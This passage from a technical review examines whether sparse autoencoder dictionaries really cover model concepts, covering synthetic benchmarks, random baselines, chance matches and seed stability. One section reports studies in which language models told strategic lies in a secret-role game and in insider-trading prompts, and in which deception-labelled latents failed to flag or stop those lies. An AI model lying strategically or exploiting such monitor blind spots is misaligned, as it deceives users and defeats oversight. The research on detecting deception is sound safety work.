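Makelov and colleagues compared it with SAEs trained only on prompts for this task and SAEs trained on web text. Altering up to six latents in the task-specific SAEs could change the word order and, to a small extent, the indirect object. With the web-text SAEs, they often had to alter 32 or more latents, which sometimes amounted to replacing nearly the whole activation. They did not tune the SAEs exhaustively, so better ones may be possible.

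The clearest failure of coverage was in one attention head, a component that selects which earlier word to copy. Its activations carry the names of both the subject and the indirect object, and both names affect the answer. The SAEs often had a latent with an F1 above 0.5 for almost every one of the 216 names as an indirect object, but never for more than 22 of them (about 10%) as a subject.

Neither dictionary size nor the amount of training data explains the difference. Makelov and colleagues tried up to 8,192 latents, although the supervised dictionary needs only about 500, and trained on 100,000 prompts, more than the number of possible combinations of names and word order. Rarity is also an unlikely cause, since the same names fill both roles. However, the directions for indirect objects are slightly longer than those for subjects. When Makelov and colleagues subtracted part of the indirect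 object's direction from each activation, the dictionary learned more subject latents and fewer indirect-object latents. They call this effect feature occlusion, and they reproduced it in artificial data where only the lengths differed. A dictionary may therefore miss a concept that is common and useful to the model because a slightly stronger one occurs alongside it.

Word order had the opposite problem. It has only two values, but the SAEs often split it among ten or more latents, each firing on a small set of prompts with no obvious shared meaning.

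This is a real language model, but the prompts follow a few templates, and both findings come from one task. People also chose the three attributes. Makelov and colleagues accept that other attributes might describe the model's computation equally well. If so, an SAE could score badly because it had learned those instead.

### Sixteen thousand invented features

Artificial activations avoid that objection because the researcher decides what the features are. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, whereas the toy model that demonstrated absorption had four features. Of the 16,384, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees, in which each parent has four children, down to three levels below the root. A child can be present only when its parent is, and only one child of a parent can be present at a time. Some features are much more common than others,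 some tend to occur together, and an average activation contains 34 features.

Latents are matched to features by the cosine similarity between each decoder direction and each true direction. The first score is the average similarity over the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds. The second, uniqueness, is the number of distinct features that are the closest match for some latent, divided by the number of latents. The third is the average F1 over all latents, with each latent treated as a detector of its closest feature.

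All three are averages over latents, so they measure how good the latents are more than how many features the dictionary lacks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use dictionaries with only 4,096 latents because they expect any dictionary for a language model to be smaller than the number of true features. Even a perfect dictionary of that size would cover only a quarter of the list. With a uniqueness of 0.8, coverage could not exceed 20%.

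The experiment covered five designs at a range of L0 values, with five seeds each. Matryoshka dictionaries matched the features best, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but their reconstruction was poor. BatchTopK and JumpReLU scored similarly, in the middle on both measures. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to fit what the earlier ones left over, had the best reconstruction but matched the features poorly. The order was the same in a version with deeper family trees, and ReLU dictionaries did badly on every measure.

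Logistic regression probes reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The labels here are exact and every feature is a direction by construction, so the gap between latents and probes cannot be due to noisy labels or to concepts that are not single directions, as it could be in real text.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the number of dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the same features overlap more, and most designs explained less of the variance. Matching pursuit SAEs explained more, even as their latents matched the features less well. They apparently used accidental overlaps between directions to improve the reconstruction.

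Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a design that fails under these conditions is very unlikely to work on a real model. That follows only if the artificial data are no harder than real activations, which nobody can check. They estimate that the overlap between directions is about what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, but they acknowledge that the true number of features, the strengths of the correlations and the shape of the hierarchy are unknown. Real features may also be arranged in a way that makes them easier to recover. In a language model, the directions for "dog" and "animal" may be related, whereas in the benchmark a child's direction is unrelated to its parent's. The benchmark is more convincing for finding out why a design fails, because a researcher can change one property of the data at a time.

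### Three features out of 3,200

The most extreme failure comes from the synthetic experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, which used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Unlike the dictionaries in *SynthSAEBench*, theirs had enough latents (3,200) to cover every direction. Their L0 was 20, equal to the average number of features present.

In the simpler of two settings, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

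TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information for the other designs, in principle, to find the features too. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that strictly limiting the number of latents used for every input makes training less likely to settle on another solution. This is a little surprising because the number of features present varied by input, typically between about 15 and 25. BatchTopK can adapt to this variation, whereas TopK always uses 20 latents.

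In the other setting, the most common features occurred in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Matryoshka dictionaries recovered a few more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones. This bias toward common features matches what Templeton and colleagues found for chemical elements and cities. Because this setting has no model, the bias here cannot come from a model's failure to learn about rare things.

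Directions are probably more crowded in this setting than in a language model. In *SynthSAEBench*, the cosine similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15. For 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the average is about 0.36. We therefore shouldn't expect a dictionary for a real model to find only one feature in a thousand.

### How a dictionary reconstructs well with the wrong latents

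One reason is that a few common features make up most of the data. In the setting with varying frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. A dictionary can explain half of the variance with latents for about 8% of the features. Adding a latent for a feature that occurs once in 300,000 inputs barely changes the loss.

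When all features are equally common, the reason is geometric. For any activation in 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it and accounts for about 12% of its squared length. A second direction can then account for a similar share of what remains. Twenty well-chosen directions can reproduce most of the activation, even if none of them is a true feature. An ordinary encoder selects directions less well because it selects all its latents at once, but training can adjust the directions to compensate.

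Training can also learn the wrong directions when features occur together. Suppose concepts A and B have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the dictionary can use only one latent per input. 80% of inputs contain both concepts, 10% contain only A, and 10% contain only B.

| Dictionary | Error when both are present | Error when one is present | Average error | Cosine with A and with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
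| One latent for A, one for B | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| One latent halfway between A and B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.71 |

The mixed latent cuts the error to an eighth, yet a test that requires a cosine of 0.8 would find neither concept.

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, turn this into a general result. They call a latent polysemantic if it mixes several concepts, and they prove that a limit on mixing can never improve the best achievable combination of sparsity and reconstruction. If the best dictionary at a given L0 mixes concepts, then an unmixed one has to use more active latents or accept a larger error. For perpendicular concepts that are either fully present or absent, they show that every unmixed dictionary satisfies

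$$\text{average squared error} + \text{L0} = \text{average number of concepts present}.$$

Each concept present either uses an active latent or adds 1 to the error. If five concepts are present on average and L0 is three, the error is two, and only mixing can reduce it further. The possible reduction depends on how often the concepts occur together. A better training method therefore cannot solve the problem if it still aims only for low error with few latents.

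The exact formula depends on assumptions that real activations violate, because their directions overlap and their strengths vary. Mencattini and colleagues present these assumptions as simplifications that isolate the effect of co-occurrence. Concepts often co-occur in language, so the pressure to mix them should be present in real dictionaries even if nobody can calculate its size.

### When one common concept takes most of the latents

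A larger dictionary might seem certain to cover more concepts eventually. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, describe how that could fail. They treat training as a decision about how to divide $N$ latents among features. If feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and has $n_i$ latents, the total loss is

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

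where $L_i$ is the loss on inputs that contain the feature. For a feature that is simply present or absent, one latent is enough and a second adds nothing. If all features are like this, the best dictionary has one latent for each of the $N$ most common, so coverage grows steadily with size.

Two latents may roughly reconstruct a manifold, such as the cycle of weekdays. Each additional latent may improve the fit a little, because each one then covers a shorter stretch of the manifold. If the manifold is very common, a tiny improvement in its fit can reduce the total loss more than a first latent for a rare concept would.

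Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most common feature was a manifold. The frequency of the $i$th most common feature fell as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, with $\alpha = 0.5$. The manifold's loss fell slowly, as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of latents assigned to it. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, a dictionary of 100 million latents recovered only 3 million features, because the other 97 million all went to the manifold.

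A short calculation shows where the figure comes from. The $n$th latent on the manifold reduces the loss in proportion to $\beta n^{-(1+\beta)}$, and the first latent for the $k$th feature reduces it in proportion to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The best division makes these equal:

$$k = \left(\frac{n^{1+\beta}}{\beta}\right)^{1/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.05$ and $n$ at 97 million, $k$ is about 2.9 million.

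The result therefore depends on two assumptions. The loss on a manifold must keep falling slowly over millions of latents, and feature frequencies must drop steeply enough that rare features are hardly worth a latent. Michaud and colleagues tested the first assumption by training small SAEs on artificial shapes. On the surface of a sphere with six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with a $\beta$ of about 0.05. But when they also let the feature's strength vary, which they consider more realistic, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. They regard this as probably the strongest argument against the pessimistic case.

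The second assumption is also doubtful. In two Gemma Scope dictionaries, the frequency of the latents fell with rank as a power law, with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74. Michaud and colleagues read these as an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7, but by their own formula the exponent is $1+\alpha$, which would make $\alpha$ negative. Most of the latents could not then go to one manifold. The same would be true under Zipf's law, which Templeton and colleagues used to explain why common concepts get latents first, because it would put $\alpha$ at zero. However, latents may not fire as often as the true features occur, so the measured exponents may not give the true $\alpha$. A more speculative estimate, based on how language models improve with size, puts $\alpha$ between 0.07 and 0.34, and the problem could still arise at those values.

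If millions of latents crowded onto one simple shape, many would point in nearly the same direction. Michaud and colleagues looked for this in Gemma Scope dictionaries and did not find it on a large scale. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one dictionary they examined closely, that neighbour was always dead. A manifold with many dimensions could hold more latents without such close neighbours, so this check does not rule out a milder version of the problem.

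## Could a matching latent be a coincidence?

Researchers can compare a latent with the feature itself when the activations are artificial, but with a language model they have only labelled examples. A latent can fit those examples, and so count towards coverage, without representing the concept. It may fit by luck, because researchers searched thousands of latents and kept the best one. Or it may respond to something that usually comes with the concept, such as a topic or a stock phrase.

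### The best of 16,384 unrelated scores

Suppose a test set has 50 texts that contain a concept and 50 that do not. Give each text a random number and treat the numbers as a detector's output. The AUROC will be 0.5 on average, but it will vary from one set of random numbers to the next. With $P$ positives, $N$ negatives and no ties, its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{P+N+1}{12\,P\,N}} = \sqrt{\frac{101}{30{,}000}} \approx 0.058.$$

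One such detector will rarely score above 0.62. But someone who searches a dictionary of 16,384 latents keeps only the highest score. If all the latents are unrelated to the concept and independent of one another, that score will typically be about 0.73, almost four standard deviations above the average.

| Positives and negatives | Standard deviation of one score | Typical best of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
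| 10 and 10 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.058 | 0.73 |
| 500 and 500 | 0.018 | 0.57 |

The number of examples affects the best score much more than the size of the dictionary does. With 50 examples of each, increasing the dictionary from 16,384 latents to a million raises the best score only to about 0.77.

The effect on coverage depends heavily on the threshold. With 50 of each and a threshold of 0.7, for a typical concept about four of the 16,384 unrelated scores would pass by chance, so a dictionary of noise would cover about 98% of any list. With a threshold of 0.8, it would cover fewer than one concept in a thousand.

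These figures illustrate the problem and do not estimate it for any real dictionary. Real latents are correlated, so 16,384 of them give fewer than 16,384 independent chances of a match. They are also zero on most inputs, and a latent that fires on only two of the 100 texts cannot score above 0.52. Averaging each latent's strength over a whole text, as the sparse-probing benchmark does, leaves fewer zeros and makes chance matches more likely.

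### Correcting for the search

The simplest remedy is to choose the latent on one half of the examples and score it on the other. With 25 positives and 25 negatives in each half, the best-scoring unrelated latent would reach about 0.81 on the first half but average 0.5 on the second. The second-half score is noisier than a score on all the examples, with a standard deviation of about 0.08.

If there are too few labels to split, a researcher can require a higher score to allow for the number of latents tried. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of a false match by the number of attempts. To keep that risk at 5% for one concept, each of 16,384 latents has to pass a test that an unrelated latent would pass about once in 330,000 tries. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, this requires an AUROC of about 0.75, or about 0.8 for a list of 100 concepts. Since real latents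 are correlated, the correction is stricter than it needs to be. The researcher can instead shuffle the labels many times and repeat the whole search each time. The best scores on shuffled labels show how high a score can be by chance with these latents, given their correlations and zeros.

Both remedies address chance matches that come from the choice of examples, but a direction can also match a concept by chance. A random direction in activation space overlaps slightly with the direction of any concept, so it carries a little information about the concept, even on new texts. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will overlap more than others. To account for this, researchers can score a random dictionary with the same rule and subtract its score from the trained dictionary's, as Klotz and colleagues did for bird photographs.

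### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues built random baselines for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They trained ordinary dictionaries on 500 million tokens of web text, along with three kinds that learn less:

- With a frozen decoder, each latent's direction stays at its random starting value, and training adjusts only the encoder.
- With a frozen encoder, the encoder weights stay random, so chance largely decides which inputs activate each latent. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
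- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction may move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting value has to stay at 0.8 or above.

These are the results for BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The probing columns give accuracy, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
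|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder came within 0.03 of the trained dictionary on one-latent probing, and the soft-frozen decoder matched it on RAVEL, which tests changing one fact about a city. A language model that used written explanations of the latents to predict where they fire was right 90% of the time for the trained dictionary and 88% for the soft-frozen one. Some latents in the partly random dictionaries had quite abstract descriptions, such as words for kindness and people's good qualities.

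However, no single baseline matches the trained dictionary on every measure. The frozen decoder scores far lower on RAVEL, and the soft-frozen one scores far lower on five-latent probing. Comparing the trained dictionary with the best baseline on each measure favors the baselines, because any one of them can supply the high score. The ties on RAVEL are also weak evidence outside layer 12, because at layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama every dictionary scored between 0.48 and 0.54, about what transferring no latents would achieve.

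Korznikov and colleagues attribute the probing scores partly to dictionary size, because some of tens of thousands of latents will correlate with a concept by chance. Luck in the choice of texts can contribute very little to the scores. The benchmark chooses latents on 4,000 texts, where the best of 73,728 latents unrelated to the concept would have an AUROC of about 0.54, and then tests the chosen latents on other texts. The baselines' latents must therefore carry information about the concepts, either because their random directions happen to overlap with the concepts' directions or because of what the rest of the dictionary learned.

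The soft-frozen decoder can still learn directions that partly match a feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its latents being able to point exactly along a given feature is below $10^{-315}$. But a latent that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction. The closest of 73,728 purely random directions would typically reach only about 0.09. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a cosine of about 0.31, and it lowered one-latent probing only from 0.659 to 0.637 and RAVEL only from 0.728 to 0.681.

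They hypothesize that ordinary dictionaries also stay close to their random starting values. In one JumpReLU dictionary, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most directions were still close to where they began. They describe their results as a criticism of current tests, not a rejection of sparse dictionaries.

In their synthetic data, TopK recovered far more features than other designs. They draw the stronger conclusion that this advantage was an artefact of the synthetic setup, because TopK's frozen versions also did nearly as well as the trained one on Gemma. That does not follow, because if these tests cannot separate a dictionary that found the true features from one that did not, similar scores are no evidence that TopK failed.

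### Dictionaries for models with random weights

Another control trains the dictionary as usual but randomises the language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. They explained 100 latents from each dictionary. To test each explanation, they marked tokens in passages and had a second language model use the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens were ones that activate the latent.

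The trained and randomised versions of the largest model had similar scores. The difference was clearer in small models. A further control, which gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, scored near chance. This helps to explain the similar scores, because a network with random weights still receives the same vector whenever "cat" occurs. A latent can therefore learn to fire on "cat", and an explanation can describe that latent correctly.

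Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates the models. For each latent, let $p_t$ be the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$, among the passages that activate it most. The entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

is 0 if the latent fires on one token and 3 if it fires equally on eight. In trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, as latents became less tied to single words. In random ones it stayed low.

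The choice of concept list therefore affects how much a match shows. A dictionary for an untrained network could pass a test that presents each concept only by name, but it would be less likely to have a latent for an idea that people express in many different words.

### A coverage measure that favours random directions

On one measure of coverage, random dictionaries do much better than trained ones. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, studied image models, taking their concept directions $\mathbf{v}_i$ from a network trained to predict human-labelled concepts. They approximate each direction by adding up latents' directions, with weights that cannot be negative and a penalty that keeps most weights at zero. If $\hat{\mathbf{v}}_i$ is the approximation, the score is

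$$\text{Cov} = \frac{\sum_i \|\hat{\mathbf{v}}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|\mathbf{v}_i\|^2}.$$

Over three image models and two collections of photographs, trained TopK dictionaries scored between 0.01 and 0.25, and untrained ones between 0.65 and 0.91.

Rocchi and colleagues say that the random dictionary's lack of learned structure inflates its score. In two dimensions, for example, positive combinations of three arrows spread around a circle can reach any point on the plane, but a hundred arrows that all point roughly north cannot reach anything in the south. Random directions are spread out like the three arrows, whereas training concentrates directions where the activations lie. With twice as many random directions as dimensions, the size Rocchi and colleagues generally used, there is an even chance that positive combinations can reach every point in the space.

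The measure can also mislead someone who compares only trained dictionaries. On bird photographs with one image model, a ReLU dictionary scored 0.73 and a TopK one 0.25, but an untrained dictionary scored 0.65, only 0.08 below ReLU. Rocchi and colleagues therefore recommend reading coverage alongside their other measures, which compare individual directions and check whether latents and concepts are active on the same pictures.

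### When a latent follows the topic

A trained latent can pass every test for coincidence and still represent the wrong concept. If most of the deceptive texts in a test set are about politics and most of the honest ones are not, a latent for politics will look like a latent for deception, even on new texts from the same source. The bird experiments address this problem by using photographs edited to change one attribute at a time.

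Where such edits are impractical, researchers can match the examples instead. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues did this for their neutrino model, whose dictionary had 1,024 latents. They compared positive and negative events that were alike in the number of pulses, the number of more reliable pulses, the total charge and the two angles of the neutrino's direction.

The AUROC of their main latent fell from 0.91 to 0.79, so part of its apparent success had come from those other quantities. The score of a weaker latent for clean events rose from 0.69 to 0.84, so unmatched data can also hide a relationship. Several latents seemed to follow the neutrino's direction, but none passed. Among clean events alone, the main latent also distinguished bright events from dim ones, with an AUROC of 0.82. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues therefore call it a latent for bright, clean events, not for signal quality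 in general.

The benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues has two tests that remove latents and measure the effect on classifiers. One of them, spurious correlation removal, starts with a probe trained on biased data. For example, if every professor in a set of biographies is a man and every nurse is a woman, a probe trained to recognise professors may partly rely on gender. The test sets a few latents related to gender to zero and measures how much better the probe then recognises the profession. The probe should improve if those latents follow gender, but removing them will also do damage if they carry information about the profession.

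Targeted probe perturbation extends the idea to several classes. It trains a probe for each class, removes the latents most relevant to one class and retests every probe. If removing the "sport" latents cuts the sport probe's accuracy from 95% to 65% and barely affects the business probe, the latents are specific to sport. If the business probe's accuracy also falls to 70%, the latents probably respond to something that both kinds of article share.

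Karvonen and colleagues focused on removing 20 latents at a time. Among dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents and L0 in the usual range, Matryoshka did best on both tests and ReLU did worst. Most designs other than Matryoshka got worse at removing spurious correlations as dictionaries grew. This decline remained when they varied the number of latents removed, so it is not fully explained by 20 latents being a smaller share of a larger dictionary.

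Of the two tests, only targeted perturbation worked best with an L0 above 400. Matryoshka's lead in spurious correlation removal disappeared on the much smaller Pythia-160M.

Both tests need labels for the concept and for the unwanted property that tends to occur with it. If nobody labeled the topic or length of the texts, a latent that tracks one of them can still pass. Korznikov and colleagues did not include removal tests in their comparison, so it does not show how well a partly random dictionary would do on them.

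### Do latents labelled "deception" fire when a model lies?

A mistaken match could do the most harm in a monitor for deception. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma et al., 2025) tested whether latents with deception-related labels respond to actual lies. The study gave language models the transcript of a party game in which the model secretly leads one side and the other players ask which side it is on. The model will probably lose if it tells the truth, but it may win if it lies. All 38 models in the main test lied at least once, though there were as few as two trials per model.

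They then looked at Gemma Scope latents whose automatic descriptions mention deception. The latents for "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not fire on most of the lies. Only one, for secrecy in interactions, fired reliably, and it may have been responding to the game's secret roles rather than to lying. Testing this would require transcripts in which the model has the same secret and tells the truth.

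Changing the latents did not help either. DeLeeuw and colleagues adjusted more than 100 latents with labels related to deception in Llama 3.3 70B, and the model kept lying even with the latents at their lowest setting. Turning down a latent for bananas, a simpler concept, did stop the model from mentioning them.

DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary and suggest that the labels may be wrong, or that the model may produce strategic lies through many latents at once. Wrong labels would not be surprising. A latent that fires on stories about betrayal can be labelled "deception" without responding to the model's own lies, and a latent that does respond to them might have an unrelated description. The result is good evidence against choosing a monitor by its label, but weaker evidence that the dictionary has no suitable latent, because showing that would require a search with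 labelled lies.

They came closer to such a search in a second experiment, with 149 prompts that invited a model to trade on inside information. They ignored the labels and ranked the latents by how much their activations differed between responses where the model made the trade and responses where it refused. The two kinds of response formed visible clusters. But the top latents had descriptions such as "securities market regulation" and "financial trading transactions", so these latents may have been responding to the subject matter. The ranking was also based on whether the model made an illegal trade, which is different from whether it lied about one.

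The search could have produced some of the differences. DeLeeuw and colleagues had about 65,000 latents to choose from and ranked them on the same prompts they then displayed. If 30 prompts had led to trades and 100 to refusals, the best of 65,000 scores unrelated to the outcome would have an AUROC of about 0.75 by chance. Scoring the top latents on new prompts would address this problem, and comparing honest and dishonest responses about the same trades would help separate dishonesty from the difference between trading and refusing.

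There may also be no latent that could match a concept such as deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that only looks up answers in a huge table. Some of its answers would count as strategic deception when judged from outside, but the system would retrieve them by the same internal process as the rest. A real language model is not a lookup table and may well have some internal sign of deception, but the example shows that this is an assumption to test. If a dictionary has no deception latent, the dictionary could be incomplete, or the model could have no such sign to capture.

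### Where trained dictionaries do better

Trained dictionaries beat the random baselines in most comparisons, so the baselines do not show that training achieves nothing. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons per measure, covering two designs, three layers and five baselines. The trained dictionary was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on one-latent probing and in 20 on RAVEL. A few of these wins were easy because some baselines failed completely. But with only three seeds, the tests can miss real differences, so the remaining comparisons do not establish that the dictionaries are equal.

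For BatchTopK, these are the trained dictionary's scores next to those of the best baseline on each measure:

| Model and layer | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 0.852 and 0.785 | 0.721 and 0.692 | 0.849 and 0.797 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | 0.887 and 0.812 | 0.806 and 0.758 | 0.900 and 0.829 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | 0.805 and 0.699 | 0.766 and 0.752 | 0.874 and 0.848 |

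The gaps between the trained dictionaries and the baselines look small partly because guessing already scores 0.5 on the probing tasks. At layer 19 of Gemma, the best baseline makes about 70% more mistakes than the trained dictionary when each can use five latents. One-latent probing is the closest of these measures to an ordinary coverage test, and it generally shows the smallest gap.

Trained dictionaries outperform untrained ones by more on some measures outside language. For one image model, Rocchi and colleagues used a linear map to predict the strengths of labelled concepts from all the latents together. The trained dictionary explained 77% of the variation and the untrained one 27%.

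The gap is widest in the board games, where latents could reconstruct most of the chess board for the trained model but almost none of it for a model with random weights. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs because its concepts already appear sparsely in the input, often as particular words, while a useful chess concept such as a fork may not. No single move in the list reveals the whole position, so a network has to learn to track it.

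## Does retraining with another random seed change what is covered?

A dictionary's training starts from random weights set by a seed, which is unrelated to the model or its concepts. If a second run with a different seed produces latents for different concepts, a coverage figure may describe one training run and not the method. Many tests have used a single run of each dictionary, often from Gemma Scope. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that, according to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, all Gemma Scope dictionaries started from the same seed, so comparing them with one another cannot show how much coverage depends on the seed.

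### Pairing the latents of two dictionaries

Latents have no fixed order. Latent 12 in one dictionary may correspond to latent 9,041 in another, so researchers have to pair them up before they can compare anything. Paulo and Belrose look for the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest total cosine similarity between the directions of dictionaries $A$ and $B$:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(\mathbf{d}^{A}_{j},\,\mathbf{d}^{B}_{\pi(j)}\big).$$

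The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing efficiently. It is applied once to the decoder directions and once to the encoder directions. A latent counts as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The encoder check is useful because two latents with similar decoder directions can fire on different inputs.

A cosine of 0.7 is very unlikely to arise by chance. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given one typically has a cosine of about 0.15 with it. But a cosine of 0.7 still allows an angle of about 46 degrees. Judged by direction alone, a latent halfway between two perpendicular concepts would therefore count as a match for a latent that represents only one of them.

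The first comparison, by Paulo and Belrose, used two dictionaries of 32,768 latents each for the output of a feedforward block in Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their seeds. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. Dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Matching each latent to its nearest neighbour, without requiring one-to-one pairs, gave almost the same share for Pythia. Most pairs were either clearly similar or clearly dissimilar, so a slightly different threshold would probably not change these shares much.

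They then trained seven more dictionaries for Pythia. About 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. If that trend continues, some latents will always be unique to their run, but nine runs is a small sample to extrapolate from.

Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model using that description predicted its firing with a score of 0.87. Its assigned partner in the second dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words. Paulo and Belrose chose this example because the first latent had such a good explanation and the second such a poor one, so it may not be typical.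 The second dictionary may also still cover these abbreviations, since another latent, or several together, might fire on them.

The overlap between seeds fell with more latents or more active latents per input, and it rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU dictionaries agreed across seeds more than TopK ones did. Earlier studies had found more than 90% of latents shared between GPT-2 runs, but they used smaller ReLU dictionaries.

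Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, that researchers should report agreement between runs as a standard measure. Their score is the average cosine similarity of the paired decoder directions, and they report about 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on a language model's activations. This is hard to compare with the 30% figure because the training settings differ and an average is a more lenient measure than the share of latents that pass a strict test. If 60% of pairs had a cosine of 1 and the rest had a cosine of 0.5, the average would be 0.80 even though 40% of the latents had no good match.

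### How often does one latent come back?

Two runs can show how many latents recur, but they say little about any particular latent. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries for layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and changed only the starting weights. For each latent $i$ in one dictionary, they counted how many of the $N = 95$ others contained a latent with a similar decoder direction:

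$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}^{(k)}_j\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

Each latent had a match in some fraction $\hat{p}_i$ of the other 95 dictionaries. This fraction averaged about 0.75, but few latents were near the average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 (a match in at least 91 of the 95) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (a match in no more than four).

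They made the same measurement for several designs at this layer:

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

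HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity. The exact shares are a little uncertain because another comparison in the same paper gives 8% unstable and 45% stable for what appears to be the same TopK setting.

ReLU is again the steadiest design, but it reconstructs less accurately. An L1 penalty does not guarantee agreement across seeds, however. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) trained ReLU dictionaries with 512 latents for small networks that solve differential equations. Only about 1.5% of the paired latents had a cosine above 0.7, and the average was 0.35. The nearest of 512 random directions in the same 128-dimensional space would have a cosine of about 0.27, so most of these pairs were not much closer than chance.

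As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text for the TopK dictionaries from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. The share also varied widely between models. In dictionaries with 65,536 latents, it was 2.4% at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

Latents that reappeared after retraining (stable latents) tended to represent different things from those that did not. Explanations mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, and phrases for 4% of unstable latents and 32% of stable ones. For example, a latent for words that begin with "Tor" was unstable and one for the phrase "no longer" was stable, though a latent for words that start with L was also stable. In a test with equal numbers of each kind, GPT-5 distinguished them with 88% accuracy from the explanations alone.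 A list of word fragments may therefore give less repeatable coverage than a list of phrases or broad topics.

Removing unstable latents also did much less damage than removing stable ones, both to the reconstruction's explained variance and to the model's prediction of the next token. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. At those rates, the unstable latents they removed accounted for about 1.6 times as many firings as the stable ones.

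These latents can still matter for coverage. A latent for a rare concept has little effect on either measure over ordinary text, but a monitor for deception might depend on it.

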